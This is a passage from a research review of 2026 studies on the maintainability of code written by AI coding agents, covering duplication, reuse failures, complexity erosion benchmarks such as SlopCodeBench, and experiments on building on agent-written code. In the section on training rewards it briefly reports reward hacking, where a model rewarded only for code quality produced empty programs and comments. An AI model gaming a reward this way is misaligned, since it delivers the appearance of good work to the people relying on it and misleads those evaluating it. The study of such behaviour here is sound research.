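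In the period when both agents' and humans' changes were tracked, the researchers found repairs to 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of humans', a little over one extra repair per hundred merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The count leaves out repairs that took longer or touched other files. Codex and Devin account for nearly all of this comparison, because it includes only four of Cursor's changes and no verified repairs to Copilot's. Over the agents' full period, Codex had the highest repair rate of the five agents, at 5.5%, despite its low revert rate in Kraishan's data.

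Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, have more recent data, from May 2025 to May 2026. They followed every new line in 182 repositories until a later commit changed or deleted it. Overall, agents' lines lasted about as long as humans', but bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of humans'. For each extra ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, the rate of change for agents' lines was about 6% higher relative to the rate for humans' lines. Review may explain this, but a project that skips review may also be careless in other ways.

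In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by humans in the same 100 projects. The agents' files received about half as many commits in the first month. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of all later commits to agents' files and 16.8% of those to human files. The researchers warn that less maintenance may not reflect good quality, because developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, and some of the files may be unused.

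Sawada and colleagues also found that humans made 83% of the later commits to agents' files, whereas Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the original agent wrote 69.6% of the repairs. These findings can both be true because the 83% covers all kinds of commits over at least six months and excludes Codex, while the 69.6% covers only verified repairs within 30 days. An agent may fix its own mistakes early on, with people extending the file later.

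Other disagreements come from small decisions about method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed 854,139 lines from 215 AIDev repositories in 88 defensible ways. For agents that developers supervise, mainly Copilot, the lines tended to last longer than human ones. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. When the analysis treated every line as independent, Devin's lines changed sooner than human ones in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. When it allowed for the fact that lines in the same project often change together, the number fell to three.

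The reasons for changes are even harder to measure. In the team's earlier study, one version of a keyword search for "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commit messages. These false matches alone made agents' code appear to need far more preventive maintenance. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, whether they found the higher rate of corrections depended on how they classified the commits. The 49% may therefore be an overestimate, although Xia and Miller checked their classifications against 100 hand-labelled commits and found close agreement.

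Together, these studies make it unlikely that projects quickly throw agents' code away, and they suggest a modest excess of bug fixes. They provide much less evidence about duplication, because a duplicate like `shippingCost` could remain unchanged for years and be counted as a success in a study of survival.

Other flaws can also go unfixed for a long time. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) traced 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 repositories. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' summary, 22.7% of the problems that automatic checks found in those commits were still in the latest version of the code.

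### Needless layers

None of these studies counts needless layers, so the evidence for Merz's complaint is still mostly testimony. Such layers barely affect the usual complexity measures. In the shop's chain of `DeliveryFeeService`, `FeePolicyProvider` and `DefaultFeePolicy`, each layer only passes the request on, without branching. Each therefore scores one for cyclomatic complexity, the lowest possible, and adds nothing to cognitive complexity. The 42% rise among Cursor's adopters must therefore have come from branches and nesting inside functions. Splitting those functions into helpers might even have lowered the measured complexity.

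One of GitClear's figures is some evidence against excessive layering. Calls to other functions in new commits fell by 35%, whereas a general spread of small helpers should have increased them. This isn't conclusive, because programmers could be calling shared functions much less often and new helpers slightly more.

Cynthia and colleagues found 114 unused function parameters, 75 of them in Cursor's 40 bug fixes. Unused parameters can be a sign of overdesign, as when a programmer adds an option for a case that never arises, but they can also be left over from an edit.

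A researcher could properly test Merz's complaint by counting the functions that have only one caller, or that only pass their inputs to another function, in agents' and humans' changes to the same projects. People would still have to judge a sample, because some of these functions are useful when a good name makes a long procedure easier to follow.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that would make the comparison fairer but has no results yet. The researchers plan to take problems that people fixed before 2021, restore each codebase to its state before the fix and ask agents to solve the same problem. They will then compare the two solutions for duplication, complexity and how heavily parts of the code depend on each other. This design removes the main weakness of the pull-request studies, in which agents and humans do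 different jobs. However, the original fixes are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

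## Why do agents add code instead of reusing it?

Suppose the online shop's owner asks an agent to print the order date in a new confirmation email. The shop stores times in UTC, which is one or two hours behind Dutch time, and it already has a function that converts them:

```python
def pretty_day(moment):
    local = moment.astimezone(AMSTERDAM)
    return f"{local.day} {MONTHS[local.month - 1]} {local.year}"
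```

The agent searches for `format_date` and finds nothing. A search for "date" returns thousands of lines, because those letters also appear in "update" and "validate". The agent stops searching and writes its own function:

```python
def format_date(moment):
    return moment.strftime("%d %B %Y")
```

This version ignores the time zone, so a customer who orders at half past midnight on 2 March gets an email with the date 1 March. Every test passes, because the test orders all have times around noon.

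A month later, another agent has to print the last day for returning an order, including the weekday. This time the search finds both functions. The agent copies `format_date`, perhaps because the name fits better, and adds the weekday to the copy. The shop's code now has three date functions, and two of them give the wrong day for orders placed just after midnight.

Researchers and developers have proposed several reasons why agents add code instead of reusing it. They have tested some of these explanations, though often by measuring something other than duplication.

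### Searching by keyword

The first agent never found `pretty_day`. Agents usually search with commands such as `grep`, which looks for exact text. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) contrasts this keyword search with semantic search, which uses an index to find passages with a similar meaning. Keyword search always covers the current code and lets the agent follow an exact name from file to file, but its long output fills the context window. It also works only if the agent guesses the right word. A semantic search for "turn a time into a readable date" might have found `pretty_day`.

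In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's agent, SuperCoder, with and without an index, using the same model on 91 tasks. With the index, the first five files the agent turned to included a correct one in 84.5% of cases, up from 44.3%, and the agent solved 50.4% of the tasks, up from 41.9%. However, a rival agent that relied on keyword search reached 75.3% and 45.3%, and the differences between it and the indexed version could be due to chance. The index clearly helped an agent that searched badly without it, but may add little to one that uses keywords well.

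Codebase size probably matters too. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* reports on 1,281 agent runs in large open-source projects. Agents with only ordinary search tools began to struggle above roughly 400,000 lines, about the size of the shop's codebase. Sourcegraph sells code search, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. On tasks with a top score of 1, its tools raised scores by 0.259 in projects of 400,000 to 2 million lines but lowered them by 0.08 in smaller ones.

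Neither company measured whether agents reused more code. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* measured this using 75 chains of five related tasks in real Python libraries. At each step, it recorded which relevant existing functions the agent opened and which it called. Across eight combinations of model and harness, agents opened 83.6% of the relevant library functions in the first task but only 35.4% in the fifth.

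Failing to look does not seem to be the main cause of duplication. If it were, reuse of those functions should have collapsed as well, but on average it fell only from about 65% to 61%. The agents had probably picked up the right calls from code they wrote in earlier tasks.

### No memory between sessions

An agent in a new session doesn't remember which functions it wrote in the last one. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team whose Codex agents wrote every line of a product, and says that anything an agent can't access while running "effectively doesn't exist". For this reason, Carlini told the agents building the C compiler to keep README and progress files up to date.

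The reuse benchmark tested the effect of such notes with one model, changing only the note in the prompt and leaving all the agent's earlier code in the project. Without a note, the agent called 30.0% of its own earlier functions that the reference solution used. With a list of their names, inputs and behaviour, it called 67.8%. With their complete source code instead, it called 29.2%, no better than without a note.

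This is good evidence that a short list helps, but the list came with explicit encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain some of the improvement. However, with the list, the agent also opened about half as many files and reused fewer of the library's own functions, 50.5% instead of 58.9%. In the shop, a list that left out `pretty_day` could have made the agent even less likely to find it.

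Forgetting can sometimes help agents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) found that agents made faster early progress on three hard tasks when they periodically restarted with an empty conversation than when they continued a long one.

Poor search or memory can't explain why agents don't reuse functions they have just read. In the main experiment of the reuse benchmark, agents opened nearly all of their own earlier functions at every step, yet the share they called fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth. One agent had written a function that centres numbers within groups. In the next task it read that function in full, then wrote the same logic again as part of a 262-line solution that passed all ten tests. The reference solution called the existing function and needed 68 lines.

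### Parallel agents

Two agents can also write the same function at the same time. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes the usual way to run several agents on one project, which is to give each its own working copy of the files. This stops them from overwriting each other's work, but it hides each agent's uncommitted edits from the others. If one agent is writing a date function for emails and another is writing one for invoices, neither will find the other's function by searching the code. If the functions are in different files, Git will merge both without reporting a conflict.

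*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier research which found that 79.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's. Many may only have been waiting for review, so the share that agents wrote at the same time is probably lower.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse agents do when they work separately. They wrote pairs of requests for the same project and either gave both to one agent or split them between two agents that didn't know about each other. When the requests needed conflicting edits to the same code, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent satisfied both in 62% of cases, while two separate agents did so in 16%. When the changes only had to fit together, the figures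 were 86% and 57%. Telling the agents about each other made little difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss.

The researchers chose pairs that need coordination, so these figures don't show how often parallel work usually fails. They also measured whether the combined code worked, which wouldn't reveal duplication such as two identical date functions. The idea that parallel agents duplicate more code than a single agent is therefore plausible but untested.

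A main agent that divides up the work may prevent some of the damage. Lyu and colleagues had single agents and teams led by a main agent build whole programs, and the teams wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions. File counts and function lengths don't measure duplication, and short functions can be the needless helpers that Merz complained about. But the teams' code was also closer in structure to the original programs than the single agents' code was.

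To avoid the problem, 11 of the 14 users interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026) divided up code and tasks so that agents running in parallel would not touch each other's work. One user had found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the jobs one at a time would have.

### Copying what is already there

The second agent in the shop found the correct function but copied the wrong one. Lopopolo reports that Codex repeats patterns already in a repository, including poor ones, and that this causes the code to drift.

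In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents imitate existing code by giving them the same task twice and changing only the code already in the project. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, agents had to fill in a missing piece of code. Similar code elsewhere in the project either handled memory safely or contained a security flaw. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was flawed. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications alongside unrelated existing ones. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure solutions was only 3.4 points lower than when there were none. Agents seem to imitate existing code much more when it closely resembles what they have to write.

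When the researchers asked the agents to review their insecure code, the agents identified the copied flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain how they had written the code, in 76.5% of cases they attributed the choice to similar code elsewhere. A model's account of its own output can be wrong, so the controlled comparison is stronger evidence. Warning the agents about existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

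Imitation is the best-tested cause, although the experiment was about security flaws rather than duplicates. Imitation explains how a bad function like `format_date` spreads, but not why the first agent wrote it. It can also encourage reuse. If ten nearby files call `pretty_day`, an agent that reads them will probably call it too.

### The risk of changing shared code

The second agent needed a weekday, which `pretty_day` doesn't print. To reuse `pretty_day`, the agent would have had to add an option to code that invoices and shipping labels depend on. A mistake there could break both, whereas a mistake in a new function could break only the code that calls it.

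*Needle in the Repo* (NITR; Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. It tests agents on 21 small C++ projects, each with a request that can be satisfied either cleanly or with a shortcut. Hidden tests check the program's behaviour, and separate checks examine its structure. In one project, the program already has code that reads and validates search filters, and the request is to accept a short form such as `status=open, priority=3`. A clean solution converts this text and passes the result to the existing code. The structure checks look for signs of a second validator, such as new code that converts text to numbers itself.

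Zhu and colleagues tested 23 configurations, some of them agents and others models without an agent's tools. Only 36.2% of attempts passed both the behaviour tests and the structural checks. Another 13.3% passed all the behaviour tests but failed on structure, so an ordinary benchmark would have counted them as successes. Three of the projects focus on reuse. All but one of the configurations passed one of these, and none passed either of the other two. The projects are so small that finding the existing code is unlikely to have been the main difficulty.

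In another project, the agent had to change how a sorting step receives shared data. Only two configurations passed, and several attempts that did change the shared structure failed to compile. Changing shared code was clearly risky here, but the risk was higher than usual because agents in NITR could read files but couldn't compile or run anything. Some of the structure checks are also debatable, such as one that requires a single general `add` function for four types of number and rejects four one-line versions, though some programmers would find those just as easy to maintain.

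No study in this report directly tests whether agents avoid reuse because changing shared code is risky. The reuse benchmark can't test this because its instructions prohibited changes to existing files. A direct test could vary how many functions depend on a shared function and measure whether agents change it less often as that number grows.

Adding code is sometimes the better choice. Lopopolo's team had Codex write a small helper for running several operations at once instead of importing a general-purpose package, partly so the helper would work with the team's own monitoring.

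### Rewards for passing one task's tests

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on that task's tests, calling `pretty_day` and writing `format_date` earn the same reward, as long as the tests miss the time-zone error. The duplicate causes problems in later tasks, but these don't affect the score. Most coding benchmarks also score each task without measuring its effect on later ones.

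Published training methods fit this description. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, finds that rewards for code generation centre on whether the code works, and recommends running tests wherever possible. But this doesn't prove that such rewards cause duplication. In the reuse benchmark, configurations that passed more tests generally reused more library code, though this is weak evidence because it comes from only four models.

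The most detailed study of where unnecessary code comes from is *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* by Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026). They examined 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot agent with 18 models. They split each finished change into blocks of neighbouring lines and traced each block to the step that wrote it. Then they undid one block at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

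On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes and other changes in Python projects, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers did. Most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. About 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'. On DeepSWE, which has longer tasks, the shares were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

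The comparison depends on which code counts as needed, because tests don't cover everything a fix should do. In a stricter check on SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues also counted untested blocks as needed if they changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's fix. The unneeded share then fell to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers. This check favours the developers, since their own fix is the standard. When the researchers counted any block that changed behaviour as needed, agents again did slightly better than developers.

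Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks while making the fix itself. Only 154 came from debugging steps, although the researchers had expected much of the unneeded code to come from there. They therefore recommend changing how models are trained, for example by removing unneeded blocks from the training examples. They didn't test this, but they cite earlier studies in which training models to make smaller edits reduced over-editing in single functions. Training can evidently change the habit, but that doesn't show that rewards for passing tests created it.

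This method also can't detect duplicates. If a researcher deleted `format_date`, the email would stop working and its test would fail, so the function would count as needed. An unnecessary layer that other code calls would also count as needed.

A more direct test would reward a model for maintainable code and then check whether it reuses more. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, found no well-documented study that used a maintainability score as the training reward and then measured the result independently. Such a reward would also be easy to exploit. In one experiment the review describes, researchers rewarded only code quality, and the model produced empty programs and comments, which contained nothing for the quality checks to flag.

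## Does agent-written code get worse as agents extend it?

Most coding benchmarks score each task separately, so an agent can choose a poor design without having to build on it. In a project like the online shop, however, each change starts from the code left by earlier changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own code.

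### How SlopCodeBench works

The researchers wrote 36 programming problems by hand and divided each into three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent receives a written specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and the folder containing its earlier work, but no record of its earlier conversations. The specifications describe only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent decides how to divide the code into files and functions. Hidden tests then check the program. The agent sees a few examples but has to work out the other cases from the specification.

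In the problem `code_search`, an early design choice can make later changes harder. The first checkpoint requires a tool that searches Python files for exact text or for a pattern such as "any four digits". The second adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches by the structure of the code, so that one rule can match `print(x)` whatever `x` is. The fourth adds automatic replacement, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version has to rewrite much of the program at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. Keeping a table of languages instead would let it add most of what each new language needs in one place.

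In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski examined what agents did at the third checkpoint in an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark. GPT-5.2-Codex already had a function that looped over the search rules and contained two copies of the code that builds a record for each match, one for exact text and one for patterns. To add structural search, it put a second loop in the same function, with two more copies of that code. The function grew to over 140 lines, and anyone who changes the format of the results has to edit all four copies.

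GPT-5.3 Codex started better. According to a follow-up post by Orlanski, it made both kinds of search return results in the same form, so that one piece of code could build the record. At the third checkpoint, it bypassed this design and wrote a separate path for structural search. It had built the right abstraction but didn't use it, much like the agents in the reuse benchmark that read their own functions and then wrote the same logic again.

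### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues wanted to measure this kind of damage separately from whether the program works. Their main measure is structural erosion, the share of a program's total complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. They first give each function a complexity mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root stops long but simple functions from dominating the total. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose the shop's code had only these three functions:

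| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| `delivery_fee` | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| `print_label` | 2 | 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

Only `delivery_fee` is above 10, so erosion is 120/137, or 0.88.

Now suppose an agent splits `delivery_fee` into three functions, each with a complexity of 5 and 36 lines. Each has a mass of 5 × 6 = 30. Erosion falls to 0 because no function has a complexity above 10, even though the code is eight lines longer and has 12 branches instead of 11. The split is an improvement if the new functions do separate jobs and have clear names, but it changes little if a programmer still has to read all three to understand any of them. The measure can't distinguish these cases. It also depends heavily on the cutoff, since a function with a complexity of 10 adds nothing to erosion, while all of the mass of one with 11 counts.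 The researchers also tried cutoffs of 8 and 12, but only to check how erosion relates to success and cost at the next checkpoint.

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. One pattern is a variable that the program sets and then uses only once.

### What happened to the code

The researchers tested 15 models with a minimal prompt to solve the specification completely, which included the line "That is all you need to do." Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end. A program will have more of these functions as it grows, but growth alone doesn't explain the rise in erosion, which is measured as a share of the total.

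One of the worst functions was `main` in Opus 4.7's solution to `forge`, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. The function reads the options a user types, and at first it left most of that work to Python's standard option reader. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced the standard reader with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. A single helper could have handled all seven options. The function had grown from 38 to 240 lines and its complexity from 13 to 92, which together raised its mass from about 80 to about 1,425.

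Verbosity rose mainly because agents copied code. Duplication grew by 96% over the runs, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. Orlanski found that, in a circuit simulator, Opus 4.5 had copied a 65-line function for reading numbers and changed the copy to also accept unknown values. Adding a parameter to the original function would have been enough. The agent then added more than 4,500 lines over the remaining checkpoints without merging the two functions.

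None of the agents completed a whole problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints. The standard is unusually strict because a program must pass every hidden test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones. In the 20-problem version, GPT-5.3 Codex's circuit simulator passed 554 of 557 tests at the final checkpoint and still counted as a failure. Scores are much higher on the core tests, which cover only what the specification states or shows. Opus 4.6 did best on these, passing them all at 67.3% of checkpoints.

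An early mistake can also lower every later score. Opus 4.6's code for a server that runs commands wrongly rejected one type of input at the third checkpoint. It passed 93 of 103 tests, seven fewer than GPT-5.3 Codex's code, and was still seven behind two checkpoints later. That fault would have lowered the score however well the rest of the code was organised.

### Would people have done better?

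For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. The agents' code was about twice as eroded (a mean of 0.68 against 0.34) and more than twice as verbose (0.44 against 0.19). Human projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) had nearly the same averages as those with more than 10,000, so the result doesn't depend on choosing famous projects.

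This result may depend on the kinds of projects compared, since nobody asked people to write the same 36 programs. A mature library can contain thousands of small functions that dilute a few bad ones, whereas a new command-line tool may have most of its logic in a few places. Established projects also tend to have test suites, which make it safer to reorganise code. The agents couldn't see the benchmark's tests and had only the ones they wrote themselves, which may have made them more reluctant to change code that seemed to work.

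Another problem with the verbosity figures is that the researchers designed their 137 patterns to catch waste in agents' code. They based the patterns on verbose code they had observed, common advice and complaints on social media, so the list probably misses some of the ways people waste lines. Erosion doesn't have this bias, because it applies the same formula to any function.

The paper also reports that agents' code deteriorates faster, with erosion rising by 0.026 per step against 0.005 in the human projects. But an agent's step is a whole new set of features, while a human project's step is the gap between two sampled commits. The researchers sampled each project's history an average of 29 times, while an agent's run has five or six checkpoints. If the drift is steady, erosion rises by about 0.15 over a human project's sampled history and about 0.12 over an agent's run. Verbosity rose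 in 68% of human projects and 75.5% of agents' runs. The difference is larger for erosion, which rose in 53% of human projects and 77% of agents' runs.

SlopCodeBench therefore gives good evidence that agents with a minimal prompt concentrate complexity in a few functions as they extend a program, but much weaker evidence that they do so faster than people would on the same job.

### Newer models

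Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard from a company that helped fund the benchmark, includes models newer than GPT 5.5. This table compares GPT 5.5 with five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which ran at the "extra high" effort setting:

| Code from | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 (high effort) | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
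| GPT 6 Sol | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Human projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The best score has risen only from 29 checkpoints to 32. Verbosity has improved more, and GPT 6 Astra's is now below the human average. Erosion has barely improved. Fable 5.1's is slightly lower than GPT 5.5's, but both are well above the human average, and GPT 6 Sol's is among the highest on the leaderboard. Effort also affects erosion, which was 0.70 for Opus 5.5 at medium effort.

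These are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether a newer model's code deteriorates as it grows or is already eroded at the first checkpoint. The leaderboard also mixes runs with different prompts without labelling them. For example, GPT 5.4 appears three times, with erosion of 0.28, 0.39 and 0.51, which correspond to the three prompts in the paper's experiment.

### Does it help to ask for better code?

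In that experiment, Orlanski and colleagues gave three OpenAI models two longer prompts. One, called "anti-slop", lists things to avoid, including enormous functions, deep nesting, trivial wrappers and "a ton of helper methods". The other tells the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then tidy it up.

Both prompts improved the code. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the average for human projects, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. A few lines of instructions removed most of the apparent gap between this model and people. This is another reason to be careful with the main comparison, because the agents there were told they only needed to solve the specification.

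With the prompts, the code mostly started out better but then deteriorated about as fast as without them. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved from the first checkpoint to the last with the anti-slop prompt. That prompt also raised costs by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. GPT 5.5 passed 9.2% of checkpoints with it, down from 14.8% without it, while GPT-5.3 Codex passed the same number either way. Part of GPT 5.5's drop may be chance, because each combination of model and prompt had only one run.

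*Beyond Passing Tests* found in its own experiments that, when the model had a single attempt, instructions to write good code increased the number of problems that an analysis tool reported and left complexity almost unchanged. SlopCodeBench's prompts may have worked better because an agent can go back over what it has written.

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) tested whether repeated feedback can stop the decline itself. They used 35 of the 36 problems and four recent models. Each time an agent edited code, the harness sent it a list of the just-edited functions with complexity above 6 and advice on simplifying them. A comparison group received the same advice at the same times, without the list.

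The advice alone reduced erosion much more for some models than for others. Claude Haiku 5.5's erosion fell from about 0.43 without any messages to 0.05, while GPT-6 Luna's fell only from about 0.83 to 0.70. With the list included, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models. The researchers detected no change in how many hidden tests the programs passed, though they couldn't rule out a small loss. So the decline is not inevitable, at least by this measure.

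This is the split of `delivery_fee` on a large scale, and Chapados and colleagues checked how much of the improvement was real. They recalculated erosion as if every helper with only one caller were still part of the function that called it. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained, so most of it had come from splitting functions, as the formula allows. But the total number of branches in those models' programs also fell by 14% to 21%, so the code had become somewhat simpler. The researchers also read the 20 largest reductions from two of the models and judged that 17 had divided the code into meaningful parts that a programmer could name and test. The typical split may be less sensible than these large ones.

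### Extending projects that people started

SlopCodeBench's agents begin with an empty folder, but most programmers hand an agent an existing project. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks from 68 real Python projects. In each task, the agents start from an old version and try to match the behaviour of a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits newer. An "architect" agent reads the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent implements them. The system then runs the tests and repeats the cycle for up to 20 rounds.

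Most of the 20 models caused at least one regression in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided regressions in more than half of the tasks. Newer models always did better than older ones from the same company. The agents weren't allowed to run the tests, which probably made regressions more common than in ordinary use.

The benchmark's main score measures how much of the gap in passing tests between the old version and the target is closed in each round. If the old version passes 200 tests, the target passes 250 and the agents' version passes 230, that round scores 30/50, or 0.6. The final score averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight, because messy code should make later work harder. Chen and colleagues treat this as a measure of maintainability, but a model that writes clean code slowly would also score badly.

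SWE-CI provides only weak evidence that code gets worse as agents extend it. In later rounds, regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models, but for 11 models each regression tended to affect fewer tests. The agents also tackle the easier requirements first, so later rounds are harder regardless of code quality.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the human developers' code on the tasks that agents completed. Most of the 20 models scored better than the developers on a tool that checks naming and formatting, but all of them scored worse on the maintainability index, a formula that takes account of complexity. The agents changed fewer lines than the developers, and the researchers suggest that the developers used the extra lines to give the code a better structure. That may be true, but the developers' version also includes several months of other work, some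 of it not covered by tests, and the prompt told the programmer agent to make only necessary changes.

A fairer test gives the same agent the same job twice, once in the developers' code and once in its own. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released as EvoClaw, did this with 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages. A milestone is a group of related commits that together add or change a feature. When each milestone started from the developers' code, the best models scored over 80%. When the agents had to continue from their own earlier work, the highest score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93% to 21%.

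The agents could still add new features throughout, but regressions accumulated faster than the agents could fix them. Most of the problems began with ordinary logic errors, where the agent changed the right part of the program but got the code wrong. Agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests did worst.

The drop from 80% to 38% partly reflects how the score is calculated. The score combines the share of required new tests that pass with the share of changed test results that are improvements. An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones that must keep passing. If an agent makes all 17 new tests pass but breaks 100 of the old ones, fewer than 2%, its score for that milestone is only about 26%. If the agent never fixes the fault, the same tests can keep failing at later milestones.

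Deng and colleagues attribute the decline to technical debt, but they measured only what the programs did, not how their code was organised. Badly structured code can pass every test, and an old fault can make tests keep failing even when the code is well structured. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) therefore treats the debt in agents' code and the test failures that agents inherit as separate problems that could make later work harder.

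## Is agent-written code harder to build on?

Like SWE-Milestone, two other studies gave agents the same tasks in developer-written and agent-written code. Both also tried to find out why the results differ. In the online shop example, an agent would add the furniture surcharge to two copies of the codebase that differ only in who wrote `delivery_fee`. If agents fail more often on the agent-written copy across many such tasks, agent-written code is harder to build on, at least for agents.

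### Building on rewritten functions

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared how well agents build on agent-written and human-written code, using a method called CodeThread. Their 1,377 tasks came from four existing benchmarks and covered 78 projects and ten programming languages. Each task is a real change to a project, such as a bug fix or a new feature, and comes with tests that check the result. Before each task, they emptied a few of the project's functions, leaving only the names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them from a description. The agent's version had to pass the project's existing tests without already completing the task. The same agent then attempted the task in two versions of the project, one with its own functions and one with the developers' originals.

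The researchers tested four models from 2025 and early 2026: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. The comparison covered the 406 tasks for which all four had produced acceptable functions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents did worse on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks often involve several files. MiniMax did equally well on both kinds of code in one benchmark. GPT-5 did better on agent-written code in two benchmarks, by 0.8 and 3.1 points, and Claude did 6.2 points better in another. That benchmark had only 16 shared tasks, so Claude's gain comes from a single task and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop there comes from two.

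The totals are more reliable. Across all runs, including those outside the shared set, agents completed about 53% of tasks on human code and 48% on agent code. The outcomes differed in 454 cases, and in 64% of these the agent succeeded only on the human code. Each agent attempted each version only once, so many of those differences are probably due to chance, but chance alone should split them about equally between the two kinds of code.

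To explain the gap, Patel and colleagues looked for features that predicted which version would succeed. When the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors, the odds that the human version would be the one to succeed were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). Those odds were also higher for easier tasks, and when the agent added more lines to its own code than to the human code in the second task. The complexity and size of the rewritten functions had no detectable effect. All these features together explain only a small part of the pattern.

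In one TypeScript project, for example, the agent added a "disabled" setting to an option on the screen, which stopped it from opening a dialog box when clicked. The existing tests didn't cover this. In the next task, the agent gave a new option the same setting, and all nine tests failed.

This is closer to an undetected fault than to code that is hard to follow. Such faults don't explain most of the gap either. The researchers used a language model to examine 262 cases in which only the human version succeeded and the agent's functions differed from it in more than style. The model traced the failure to that difference in 54 cases. The cause of most of the other failures is unknown.

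CodeThread also gives agents little chance to make the design mistakes that developers complain about, because the agents fill in a fixed list of functions and have less reason to add layers or write duplicates elsewhere. Another language model generated the descriptions they work from, so some of the changed behaviour may come from gaps in those descriptions.

### Three changes in a row

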